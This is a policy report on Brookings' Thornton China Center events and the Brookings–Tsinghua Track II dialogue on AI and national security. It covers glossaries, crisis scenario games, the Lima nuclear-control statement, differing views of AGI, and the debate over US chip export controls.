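# Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center: public events on the US–China AI rivalry

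## The center, its events and who spoke at them

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit public policy research organization in Washington, D.C. Its Foreign Policy program includes the John L. Thornton China Center (the Thornton China Center), which works on US–China relations and China's internal development. The center publishes books, articles and op-eds. Brookings' *John L. Thornton China Center* also lists public programs, roundtables, conferences and Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts) among the center's activities. Since about 2019, the center's scholars have discussed AI at public events and in private talks with Chinese counterparts.

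### The scholars and the funders

Ryan Hass, a senior fellow who holds a chair in Taiwan studies, directs the center and took part in at least four of the thirteen events in the tables below. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the center, studies China's AI industry and policy. In April 2026 he testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, describing a Chinese strategy that runs from chips and computing infrastructure up to models and applications (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). R. David Edelman, a nonresident senior fellow at the center, has his main post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he directs a project on technology, the economy and national security. All three took part in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Brookings, 2026), an episode of the podcast The Beijing Brief.

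Brookings names the funders of some of this work. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, paid for the unofficial AI talks with Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). At a January 2025 webinar about the talks, Brookings (2025) credited Minderoo with making both the talks and the webinar possible. The chipmaker Intel supported a March 2019 panel that included one of its lawyers, according to the transcript, Brookings' *How China and the U.S. Are Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The moderator thanked Intel from the stage.

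### Chips, export controls and two kinds of talks

Much of the debate at these events concerns compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialized chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, linked together and running for weeks or months. Developers also need chips to answer users once the model is trained. A country short of chips can therefore train fewer large models and serve fewer customers with the models it has.

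Few companies can supply the best chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. This concentration lets the United States and its partners restrict supply.

US export controls ban or require a license for the sale abroad of certain goods, including advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese customer has to apply to the Commerce Department, which can refuse. Some of the rules also cover goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The first broad controls on advanced chips for China date from October 2022. In pursuit of related aims, Washington has also offered incentives for domestic chip production and deepened its work with Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, according to Brookings'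 *Strengthening US semiconductor supply chain resilience*. The main dispute is whether the controls slow Chinese AI enough to justify the lost American sales and the added incentive for China to build its own chip industry.

The two governments also talk to each other about AI. In these government dialogues, known as Track I, officials speak for their states and can make commitments. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two sides had agreed to set up a China–US AI Dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily. The ministry expected the next exchange in November.

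Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019. Participants in a Track II dialogue are experts who do not negotiate for anyone. They cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can try out ideas that officials could not yet raise, and then report back. According to Brookings, the two teams met quietly in neutral countries and kept going through two US administrations and a pandemic.

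The Track II talks may have influenced official policy in one case. Participants agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima. Brookings presented this with pride, though officials on both sides could have reached so basic a principle without help.

### How a public event works

Brookings announces each event in advance with a date, a short description and a registration link. Some events take place at its building on Massachusetts Avenue and are webcast live, and others are online only. A moderator introduces the speakers, questions them and then takes questions from the audience. Online viewers send questions by email or post them on social media under a hashtag. Most of the events covered in this report lasted about an hour.

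An event's format affects how hard anyone presses the speakers. On a panel, people with different views answer the same question and can correct each other. A "fireside chat" is a conversation with one or two guests, so any challenge has to come from the moderator or the audience. Brookings generally posts a video afterwards and, for many events, a transcript.

The transcripts contain errors. Brookings labels several of them uncorrected, and software produced the one from January 2025. The 2019 transcript has the moderator saying that Hass writes on "us trying to relations", where he plainly said "US–China relations". Brookings (2023), the transcript of a webinar on generative AI, has "Emergency Technology Initiative" instead of "Emerging Technology Initiative". A wrong figure or a missing "not" would be harder to spot than these errors, so a recording is better evidence of exact wording.

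Unlike a public event, the Beijing Brief podcast has no audience to ask questions. All the speakers in its two AI episodes of summer 2026 were from the center. Hass spoke with Chan and Edelman on June 23, and with Edelman alone on July 1. Hass and Edelman recorded the second episode, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), on the sidelines of a United Nations conference and drew on seven years in a Track II dialogue. Such episodes are good evidence of what the center's scholars think and go into more detail than a panel usually allows, but they are a weaker test of those views because no outside critic takes part.

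Track II meetings are closed, so outsiders learn only what participants choose to publish or describe later. This is largely why the January 2025 webinar is valuable.

### Events of the center, and recent events with an unconfirmed host

The Thornton China Center certainly hosted three of the events in the first table. The first was a fireside chat on Tuesday, February 25, with John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the two leaders of the House committee on competition with China. Brookings gives no year, but the weekday and the mention of a new Congress fit 2025. Brookings reported that in May 2026 the center hosted Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Thom Tillis to launch a project on how the United States can sharpen its advantages over China. Hass, the moderator, called the project a multi-year effort across Brookings in *US-China Competition* (Brookings, 2026). The third was the conversation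 with Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, which the center announced in *What's next for US-China relations?* (Brookings, 2026).

These three events were about the US–China rivalry as a whole, with AI as one topic among many. None had AI or chips as its announced subject.

The events devoted to AI are harder to attribute to the center. Brookings' *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026) announced an online discussion for October 6, which Brookings listed for that Tuesday from 10 to 11 a.m. China Daily reported on a Brookings discussion of AI safety and US–China dialogue held the same Tuesday and named three speakers: Chan, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China. China Daily did not give the event's title, but it is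 very likely the same event because the day and subject match. The host and moderator remain unidentified. Chan's participation is only weak evidence that the Thornton China Center hosted it, because Brookings scholars often sit on panels that other units organize.

Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a November 23 online discussion of the new government dialogue and the incident channel. The event's host, moderator and speakers remain unidentified.

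Brookings also listed a September 12, 2025, conversation about the trade wars with Michael Froman, a former US trade representative who now heads the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Date | Title or subject | Host | Moderator | Speakers | Transcript or recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2025 | AI and US–China security relations (webinar) | Brookings; unit unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Panel on the dialogue with Tsinghua CISS | Automated transcript, Brookings |
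| February 25, 2025 | Congress and competition with China (fireside chat) | Thornton China Center | Unconfirmed | John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi | Unconfirmed |
| September 12, 2025 | US-China trade wars: A conversation with Michael Froman | Brookings; unit unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Michael Froman | Unconfirmed |
| May 11, 2026 | US-China competition: Policy priorities from Capitol Hill | Thornton China Center | Ryan Hass | Jeanne Shaheen, Thom Tillis | Transcript, Brookings |
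| October 2, 2026 | What's next for US-China relations? A conversation with Kevin Rudd | Thornton China Center | Unconfirmed | Kevin Rudd | Webcast announced; recording unconfirmed |
| October 6, 2026 | How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety | Brookings; unit unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Very likely Kyle Chan, Matt Sheehan, James Andrew Lewis | Webcast announced; recording unconfirmed; press report, China Daily |
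| November 23, 2026 | What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue? | Brookings; unit unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Webcast announced; recording unconfirmed |

### Earlier events, mostly from other parts of Brookings

Brookings held public discussions of Chinese technology well before 2025, and units other than the China Center ran at least three of them. The Center for East Asia Policy Studies hosted the September 2023 panel on semiconductors, according to Brookings' announcement. That panel is the easiest to misattribute to the China Center because Hass moderated it and it dealt directly with chip controls. The panelists discussed the purpose of US chip policy, its chances of success and its effect on the partner countries central to the supply chain.

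A year earlier, the Foreign Policy program as a whole had hosted Tarun Chhabra, then the White House's senior director for technology and national security, to discuss the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production. Brookings dates the webinar to September 30, and the transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022), gives the year. That was one week before the Commerce Department issued the first broad chip controls.

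The Brookings unit that hosted three more events is unconfirmed. Jessica Brandt moderated the July 2023 webinar on generative AI and geopolitics. Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative is the most likely organizer, because she and panelist Chris Meserole both worked for it. Brookings' *Does the US Need to Seek to Limit China's Economic Growth* (2023) records an October 2023 debate on whether the United States has to limit China's growth to protect itself. Hass introduced the debate, and a former Wall Street Journal editor moderated it. The third event, a webinar documented in Brookings' *Global China* (2020), examined the worldwide reach of Chinese technology.

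| Date | Title or subject | Host | Moderator | Speakers | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2019 | How China and the U.S. are advancing artificial intelligence | Center for Technology Innovation | Darrell West | Robb Gordon, Ryan Hass, Nicol Turner Lee | Brookings |
| May 8, 2020 | Global China: Assessing China's technology reach in the world | Unconfirmed | Chris Meserole (infrastructure panel) | John Allen, Jason Matheny, Carrick Flynn and others | Brookings |
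| September 30, 2022 | Global China: US-China relations through the lens of technology competition | Foreign Policy program | Chris Meserole | Tarun Chhabra, Melanie Sisson, Sarah Kreps | Brookings |
| July 19, 2023 | Generative AI and geopolitics | Unconfirmed | Jessica Brandt | Samm Sacks, Marietje Schaake, Chris Meserole | Brookings |
| September 22, 2023 | Strengthening US semiconductor supply chain resilience | Center for East Asia Policy Studies | Ryan Hass | Jason Hsu, Chris Meserole, Melanie Sisson, Andrew Yeo | Brookings |
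| October 4, 2023 | Whether US security requires limits on China's economic growth (debate) | Unconfirmed | Bob Davis | Cameron Kerry, Mary Lovely, Pavneet Singh, Liza Tobin | Brookings |

At the 2019 panel, three years before the chip controls, Hass said he expected AI to speed up the rivalry between the two countries. He thought AI in weapons systems would raise the risk of rapid escalation, and he hoped this danger would push both governments towards common rules. In trade, he feared a split into two incompatible technological systems and saw the dispute over 5G mobile networks as an early sign. He also thought either country might use AI to interfere in the other's political affairs. He saw room for cooperation in medicine and education, and in coping with the social disruption that AI would bring to both countries.

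Robb Gordon, the Intel lawyer, described the commercial side from Shanghai. He said a foreign company that wanted to succeed in China had to share some technology, and that local engineers often left after about two years and took what they knew to their next employer. He treated this as a part of doing business that a company should accept knowingly. Export controls address only part of that problem, since restricting chip sales does little to stop engineers from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

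Hass misdescribed a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that afternoon when he said the United States and China would capture 70 percent of $15.7 trillion in "profits" from AI by 2030. Brookings described the same sum as what AI would add to the global economy, a far broader measure that includes wages and gains to consumers as well as company earnings. The correction doesn't affect Hass's point that the two countries would pull away from the rest of the world, because that point rests on the 70 percent share.

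## The January 2025 webinar with Tsinghua University

On January 10, 2025, ten days before Donald Trump began his second term, Brookings and Tsinghua CISS held a webinar about their private talks on AI and national security. Ryan Hass moderated, and Colin Kahl opened the session. Kahl, a Stanford professor and former under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, had led the American delegation to the talks for about two years.

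Three of the five panelists joined from China: Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS; Dong Ting, a fellow there; and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai. The other two were Chris Meserole and Jacquelyn Schneider. Meserole had helped start the talks while at Brookings and now ran the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Schneider directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

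Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, also spoke at the start. He argued that AI could prevent wars, as nuclear weapons have, because it would let armies threaten the leaders who decide on war while sparing citizens. None of the panelists took up the idea. One weakness is that a leader who fears a sudden strike on himself has a strong reason to strike first.

The automated transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), labels the Chinese speakers by their given names and attributes several of Hass's questions to Kahl, although the panelists thanked "Ryan" (Hass) when they answered. It often renders "AI" as "air", so an audience question about "air superiority" was almost certainly about AI. Xu's China Daily report, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025), quotes several of the speakers and has cleaner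 versions of a few garbled remarks.

### How the talks began and how they worked

Xiao traced the talks to July 2019, when Tsinghua hosted an international security forum with a special session on AI. Afterwards, Brookings asked the chair of CISS, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about a dialogue between the two countries. She was almost certainly Fu Ying, though the transcript has "the matter of when" in place of her name. The first round took place that October. There had been eleven rounds by the time of the webinar, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted fourteen by June 2026.

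Meserole explained the American motive. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had persuaded many people that AI was advancing faster than expected, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. He feared two rivals who built military AI without talking would misread each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted. He thought rules for nuclear weapons had started between two superpowers and later spread to other countries, and he hoped rules for AI could do the same.

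The teams agreed to keep the talks private and published nothing about them for the first few years. Participants got to know each other over dinners and side conversations at the in-person meetings, which helped when the pandemic forced the talks online. Xiao said the Chinese side drew on a pool of more than twenty experts, who also met among themselves.

The subjects were fairly technical, including how a weapon identifies its target, what data its makers trained it on and whether its use complies with international law. The teams had reached some agreement by April 2024, when Hass and Kahl wrote for Brookings that both sides wanted AI-enabled weapons to follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

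### Written memos and the arms-race argument

In the early rounds, each team wrote memos and sent them to the other before the meeting. Meserole thought the most valuable ones described how AI systems fail.

If military planners in one country believe that their rivals do not understand how AI can fail, they will expect the rivals to skip safety testing and deploy AI weapons early. The planners then fear that careful testing will put them behind, so they cut their own testing short. The rivals notice the rush and draw the same conclusion about them. Both countries end up with poorly tested weapons, even if both would have preferred to go slowly.

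The memos were meant to prevent the first step in this chain. Once each side had read a competent account of AI failures from the other, neither could argue at home that the other did not understand the technology. Meserole believed this had helped answer people who wanted to rush AI into military systems.

This is a good argument, but it only applies to countries that don't know the dangers. A country that knows them may still hurry if it thinks being first is worth the risk. Qi Haotian, a contributor to the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, similarly expects each country to see the other's new deployments as pressure and spend more in response, with neither willing to look weak. Meserole also gave no example of a military program that either country had slowed or tested more thoroughly because of the memos.

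### The glossary

The teams soon found that they were using the same words for different things. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, encountered this problem in a separate series of unofficial US–China talks. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), he said the two sides had been "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing.

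Brookings and CISS therefore compiled glossaries. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including autonomy, lethality and human-machine interaction. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* appeared on August 30, 2024. Xiao said the teams had been encouraged by the example of the five main nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

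The two teams wrote separate glossaries, and neither agreed to the other's definitions, so the label "common" glossary, which speakers used at the webinar, is misleading. The American experts drew on US government publications where they could, but they do not present their definitions as official.

In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts divide weapons into offensive and defensive, while the American experts divide them into lethal and non-lethal and have no offensive or defensive category. If a Chinese official proposed looser rules for "defensive" AI weapons, an American who had read both lists would at least know to ask what "defensive" covered.

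Dong's example was "meaningful human control". Under the American definition, operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and can control the weapon effectively because it has been tested and they have been trained. Dong said the aim was to find out why the two sides defined such terms differently, more than to agree on a definition. The differences showed her what each side was afraid of.

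The teams continued their work at the twelfth round in February 2025, where they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Some of the American definitions are odd. Under one, permanent harm to a fifth of the world's population is enough to count as an "existential risk", a term most writers keep for human extinction or something close to it.

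### The scenario games

Schneider designed many of the scenarios that the teams discussed. She began with short hypothetical cases, partly to get the participants away from prepared statements. The subjects included accidents with conventional weapons, disinformation, and the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Schneider took care that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident.

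An invented example shows how such a game could work. Country A keeps an unmanned patrol boat near a disputed reef. The boat's software scans for missiles and can fire without an operator's approval. One evening, rough seas distort the radar signal. The software mistakes a patrol plane from Country B for a missile, and the boat shoots it down, killing the pilot. Within an hour, A's government announces that the shooting was an accident.

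B's leaders have to decide whether to believe this announcement. It is almost useless as evidence, because A would say the same after a deliberate attack. B's admirals want to put their own automated defenses on alert, which would leave less time for human checks and make a second mistake more likely. A's leaders know that the first shot was an accident, but they can see only that B is preparing to fight.

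In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar on the American team, divides a crisis like this into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. In the example, the initiation is the distorted signal, which B cannot observe. B sees the shot and the dead pilot, and has to choose a response while guessing at the cause.

The players then ask what could have stopped the crisis from growing. Since they do not know which country is theirs, they have little reason to defend either side. A player who wants B to be patient has to say what proof B should receive, perhaps the boat's software logs. Another might want A to keep those logs secret, but would have to accept that B could do the same after its own accident. The exercise is supposed to reveal interests both countries share, whichever made the mistake. It can also expose disagreements, for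 example about how much proof is enough.

Participants in the separate talks that Shanahan attended did a similar role-play, in which a faulty algorithm caused a weapon to kill the other country's pilot. They concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident, then drafted standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. Replying to Sisson, Kahl later suggested that both militaries require a human to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. Under that rule, the boat in the example could not have fired on its own.

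The Brookings and Tsinghua teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found the choices informative because each side tended to pick the dangers that worried it most. Lu said he had learned from the games that AI would give commanders better information faster but would also create uncertainty that could lead to escalation.

It is less clear how much the games reveal about a real crisis. The players are experts who have known each other for years, and hiding the countries' identities removes much of the mistrust that would make a real accident so dangerous. Schneider herself called her account of the games "pretty optimistic".

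### Why the Chinese participants doubted AGI

Hass said his Chinese colleagues had seemed more skeptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive, and he asked them why.

Dong offered a philosophical explanation and several practical ones. In Chinese thought, she said, intelligence grows through experience and is never complete, while Western philosophy leaves more room for knowledge beyond experience. A finished "general" intelligence might therefore seem more plausible to Americans. She added that Chinese companies focused on useful applications and that many Chinese experts doubted that large language models were the only route to AGI. Chinese start-ups also had to make money quickly because their investors were less able to wait.

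Lu spoke only for himself. He thought the current technology was good at generating text and images but would not lead to AGI.

The philosophical explanation is the weakest. Xiao told the same audience that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about AGI and that some firmly expect it soon, which would be strange if a national tradition determined their views. Western researchers are also split, and in the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Lu himself cites the dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two leading AI scientists, over whether large models can lead to AGI.

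Figures from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment support the point about money. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion and that of leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

The difference remained in 2026, though it had narrowed. Lu wrote in June that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI and that Chinese policy still put applications first. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Times that the Chinese were still not as "AGI-pilled" as the Americans. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubted that China was so uninterested in AGI. He thought Chinese laboratories trailed because they lacked compute, not because they had chosen another goal.

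Lu's view had also shifted by 2026. He now described AGI as a strategic issue for governments, although he still thought its arrival very uncertain. His earlier picture of AI as a generator of text and images was soon outdated. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

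Schneider's point was probably the most useful in this exchange. She said that AGI was a matter of degree, and that the key question was whether leaders believed a system was good enough to make major decisions for them. A government that overrated a weak system could hand over too much to it.

### Did the talks lead to the Lima statement?

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

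At the webinar, Kahl did not go so far as to say that the talks had led to the presidents' agreement. Forrest went further and credited the glossary, which had come out eleven weeks before the summit. *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use*, a report in the Australian newspaper Geraldton Guardian, said the talks had directly produced the agreement.

The dates fit, since Hass and Kahl's article for Brookings came out on April 5, 2024, seven months before Lima, and already listed human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons among the teams' shared views. The experts also had a plausible route to the officials. A participant in Shanahan's talks told DefenseScoop that former officials could brief their old colleagues "over a beer", and credited unofficial talks with getting AI onto the agenda of the presidents' 2023 summit. But this participant was anonymous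 and was praising their own work in a different dialogue.

Better evidence supports a simpler explanation, that the two governments negotiated the statement themselves. In November 2023, the White House already wanted to discuss AI's role in nuclear command with China, according to China specialist Bonnie Glaser in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals of this kind, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. He called unofficial talks valuable but did not connect them with Lima.

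Two other accounts also omit the unofficial talks. Chivvis (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, drew on interviews with officials and attributed that period's progress to sustained diplomacy. *China, US launch AI dialogue*, a 2026 newsletter article, traced the statement to the governments' own meeting on AI in May 2024. These omissions do not prove much, since officials have little reason to share the credit.

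MacCarthy and Schonander raise the more serious objection that each government already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons, for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. If they are right, agreement among experts on the principle cannot have made the difference, because nobody disputed it.

China's reasons for agreeing to make the statement jointly with the United States remain unclear. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan about this, noting that China had recently refused to sign a similar text in Seoul. Sullivan answered that he could not speak to China's decision-making, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). An account from a Chinese official could settle the question, as could a paper from the unofficial talks that appeared in the negotiations. Neither Kahl nor Xiao cited such evidence at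 the webinar. The talks may well have made the idea familiar to people whom the two governments listened to, but the evidence does not show that the talks produced the statement.

The statement is also narrow. It does not define "human control", and a president who spent two minutes approving an AI-recommended strike might satisfy it. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, warned in his reply to Sisson that the human role in many weapons systems amounts to formal approval. In the 2026 CISS report, he called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposed examining such systems step by step to find the risks.

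Kahl wanted to add a promise that neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged President Trump to reaffirm human control and to pass the details to working-level experts.

### What held the talks back

Xiao said that falling trust between the two countries and their sharper technological rivalry had made it harder to agree on measures to build confidence, and that the talks became more difficult when Washington announced more sanctions. She still thought the talks had met their original goals, but she described the trust they had built as trust "among our experts", which is much more limited than trust between governments. Hass similarly said on a Brookings podcast in July 2026 that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then progress came in jumps.

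Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense asked from the audience where the American and Chinese militaries were taking similar approaches to AI and where they differed. Nobody volunteered to answer. Schneider then explained that no one on the panel could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies on military AI while the American side was still waiting for comparable documents from China. None of the Chinese panelists replied. This was a basic question to leave half answered after eleven rounds on AI and national security, although a public webinar may have been the wrong place to ask it.

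Another viewer asked whether an arms race was inevitable. Meserole expected both countries to keep investing and thought the outcome would depend on how well each understood the other's intentions. Lu said China was worried about an arms race and was holding back. He offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with Qi's later description of both countries investing heavily in military AI.

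In the last minute, Schneider said that medical AI is not part of an arms race. She said the technologies to worry about are those that make a country's intentions harder to read or make attacking more attractive.

Intentions are particularly hard to read with AI. Lu had cited cybersecurity as a warning. Governments agreed on rules of good behavior there but could not check who was following them, so they ended up accusing each other. He hoped that AI safety would go better because it is more technical. Kahl's reply to Sisson gives reason to doubt this, because a drone that runs on AI can look exactly like one that does not, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart could give away military secrets.

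## What speakers argue about the AI race and chip export controls

Senior members of the Trump administration often describe AI as a race against China, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has called it an arms race. Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman both rejected the idea of a race in the June 23, 2026, episode of Brookings' podcast The Beijing Brief. The episode is the fullest record of what the center's scholars think the two countries are competing for, but nobody in it argued for the administration's view.

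### What the two countries are competing for

Chan said the idea of a race "flattens everything". In his view, American AI companies are competing to build AGI first, while China's government mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools, drug research and public services. In May, on another podcast, The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he said the two countries' goals were so different that it was hard to call it a race.

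Edelman agreed that the slogan was too simple, but he gave racing a larger place in Chinese thinking than Chan did. He said the idea of racing was built into China's politics and economy, whereas Americans used it mostly to justify their policies after the fact. He gave no Chinese example, and the two men did not discuss their disagreement further.

Edelman also thought the race had no clear finish line. He said that nobody will announce the arrival of AGI, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. He cared more about which country spreads AI through its economy, which he compared to the spread of 5G mobile networks. The United States built 5G networks, but its security officials despaired at relying on equipment made elsewhere.

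Hass mostly asked questions. He noted at the start that the administration uses the race to explain its push for more energy and lighter regulation. At the end, he said the conversation had made him more optimistic that the United States could use AI to improve conditions at home.

When Hass asked which country would lead in innovation, Edelman chose the United States because it attracts talented researchers from around the world, gives them freedom to experiment and has plenty of investors. He warned that the country could squander its advantage in talent. Chan agreed about software but expected faster progress in China on robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. China has the largest supply chain for robot parts, and its factories can put the robots to work. The robots collect data that developers use to improve the next generation.

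In his April testimony to Congress, Chan was more cautious about this Chinese advantage. He said that Waymo and Tesla were widely seen as the world leaders in self-driving technology, and that American companies had some of the best AI models for robots. But he thought they might struggle to manufacture on China's scale.

### How limited compute shaped Chinese AI

The testimony, dated April 16, 2026, also gives the spending figures behind Chan's account. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On the June podcast, Chan cited estimates of a trillion dollars or more in spending on American data centers and computing in 2027.

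Export controls explain only part of this gap, because Chinese companies also have much less capital. Even if Washington let Alibaba buy any chip it wanted, Alibaba's planned budget would still be less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Edelman suggested that a few American companies probably had more spare cash than the Chinese state could direct to AI, though he invited others to check the math.

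Electricity is China's main advantage. According to Chan, China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it had added as much capacity as the entire US grid has. About 80 percent of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, so the comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage. Edelman said American data centers face long waits for new power to reach the grid, and that many announced projects were not on track to be finished.

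Chan had set out his main argument in the Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races*, published on March 9, 2026. He argued that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reaches a similar conclusion and attributes China's constraints largely to US export controls.

Efficiency comes first in this account because developers with few chips have to get more out of each one. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only some parts of the model for each piece of text. Developers also store the model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and computing power but can make the answers worse if they take it too far. American labs also work on this kind of compression, but Chan thinks it is more central to Chinese research.

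Another shortcut is distillation, in which developers train their own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns. Chan wants the practice stopped but doubts that it fully explains China's progress. He points to the original techniques in Chinese labs' published papers, which are good evidence. He also notes that as many as half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese, but this is weaker evidence because many of them may have worked in the United States.

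Efficient models spread more easily because they are cheap to run. Chinese companies also publish many of their models with open weights. Edelman compared a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe, though he added that many "open" models leave out important details, such as the training data. Open weights also help a company that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own computers.

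Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Downloads do not measure use, but he also cited Airbnb, whose chief executive said its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Edelman said other American companies had told him privately that they were uneasy about Chinese models but used them because they cost about 5 percent as much. He also heard European officials worry that Washington might one day restrict their access to American AI, which is another reason to want a model that nobody can cut them off from.

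The last step is robotics, which combines cheap AI models with China's manufacturing base. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

Efficient models still need chips, however. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, nearly ran out of server capacity after releasing its Kimi K3 model in 2026 and paused new subscriptions, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. A cheap model with millions of users can need more compute than an expensive one with few customers.

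The dispute over whether China lacks interest in AGI or only the chips to pursue it also matters for export policy. Selling China more chips could start a race to AGI if chips are all it lacks, but not if it lacks interest. Chan thinks both explanations are partly true and does not say which matters more. He acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, so at least some labs would probably use extra chips to pursue it.

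### The case for and against chip controls

Supporters of the controls believe America's lead in AI depends on its lead in compute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) put the US share of the world's AI supercomputing at nearly 75 percent. It called this lead tenuous because most of the computing capacity for the 2030s had yet to be built. In the PBS interview *Trump should hold the line and block AI chips from Chinese market*, former ambassador to China Nicholas Burns opposed any sale of advanced AI chips there. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity executive who testified at the same April hearing as Chan, also favors tighter controls.

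Chan accepts much of this case. He told Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese AI by making it harder for labs to get large amounts of compute. On the podcast, he said the United States should keep its lead in certain areas, such as cyber capabilities. He thought it would be dangerous if China got a model like Claude Mythos first and could test it on American defenses.

The controls on chipmaking machines add to the effect by keeping Chinese manufacturers from buying ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The manufacturers have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which raises the cost and yields fewer working chips. Chan considers this China's main bottleneck in the near term.

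The case against the controls is about the longer term. Chan argues that they have pushed China to build nearly the whole semiconductor supply chain at home, which he believes no country has ever done. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41 percent, with Huawei making about half of those sales. For 2026, Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips, and a smaller rival, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. Chinese factories aimed to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years.

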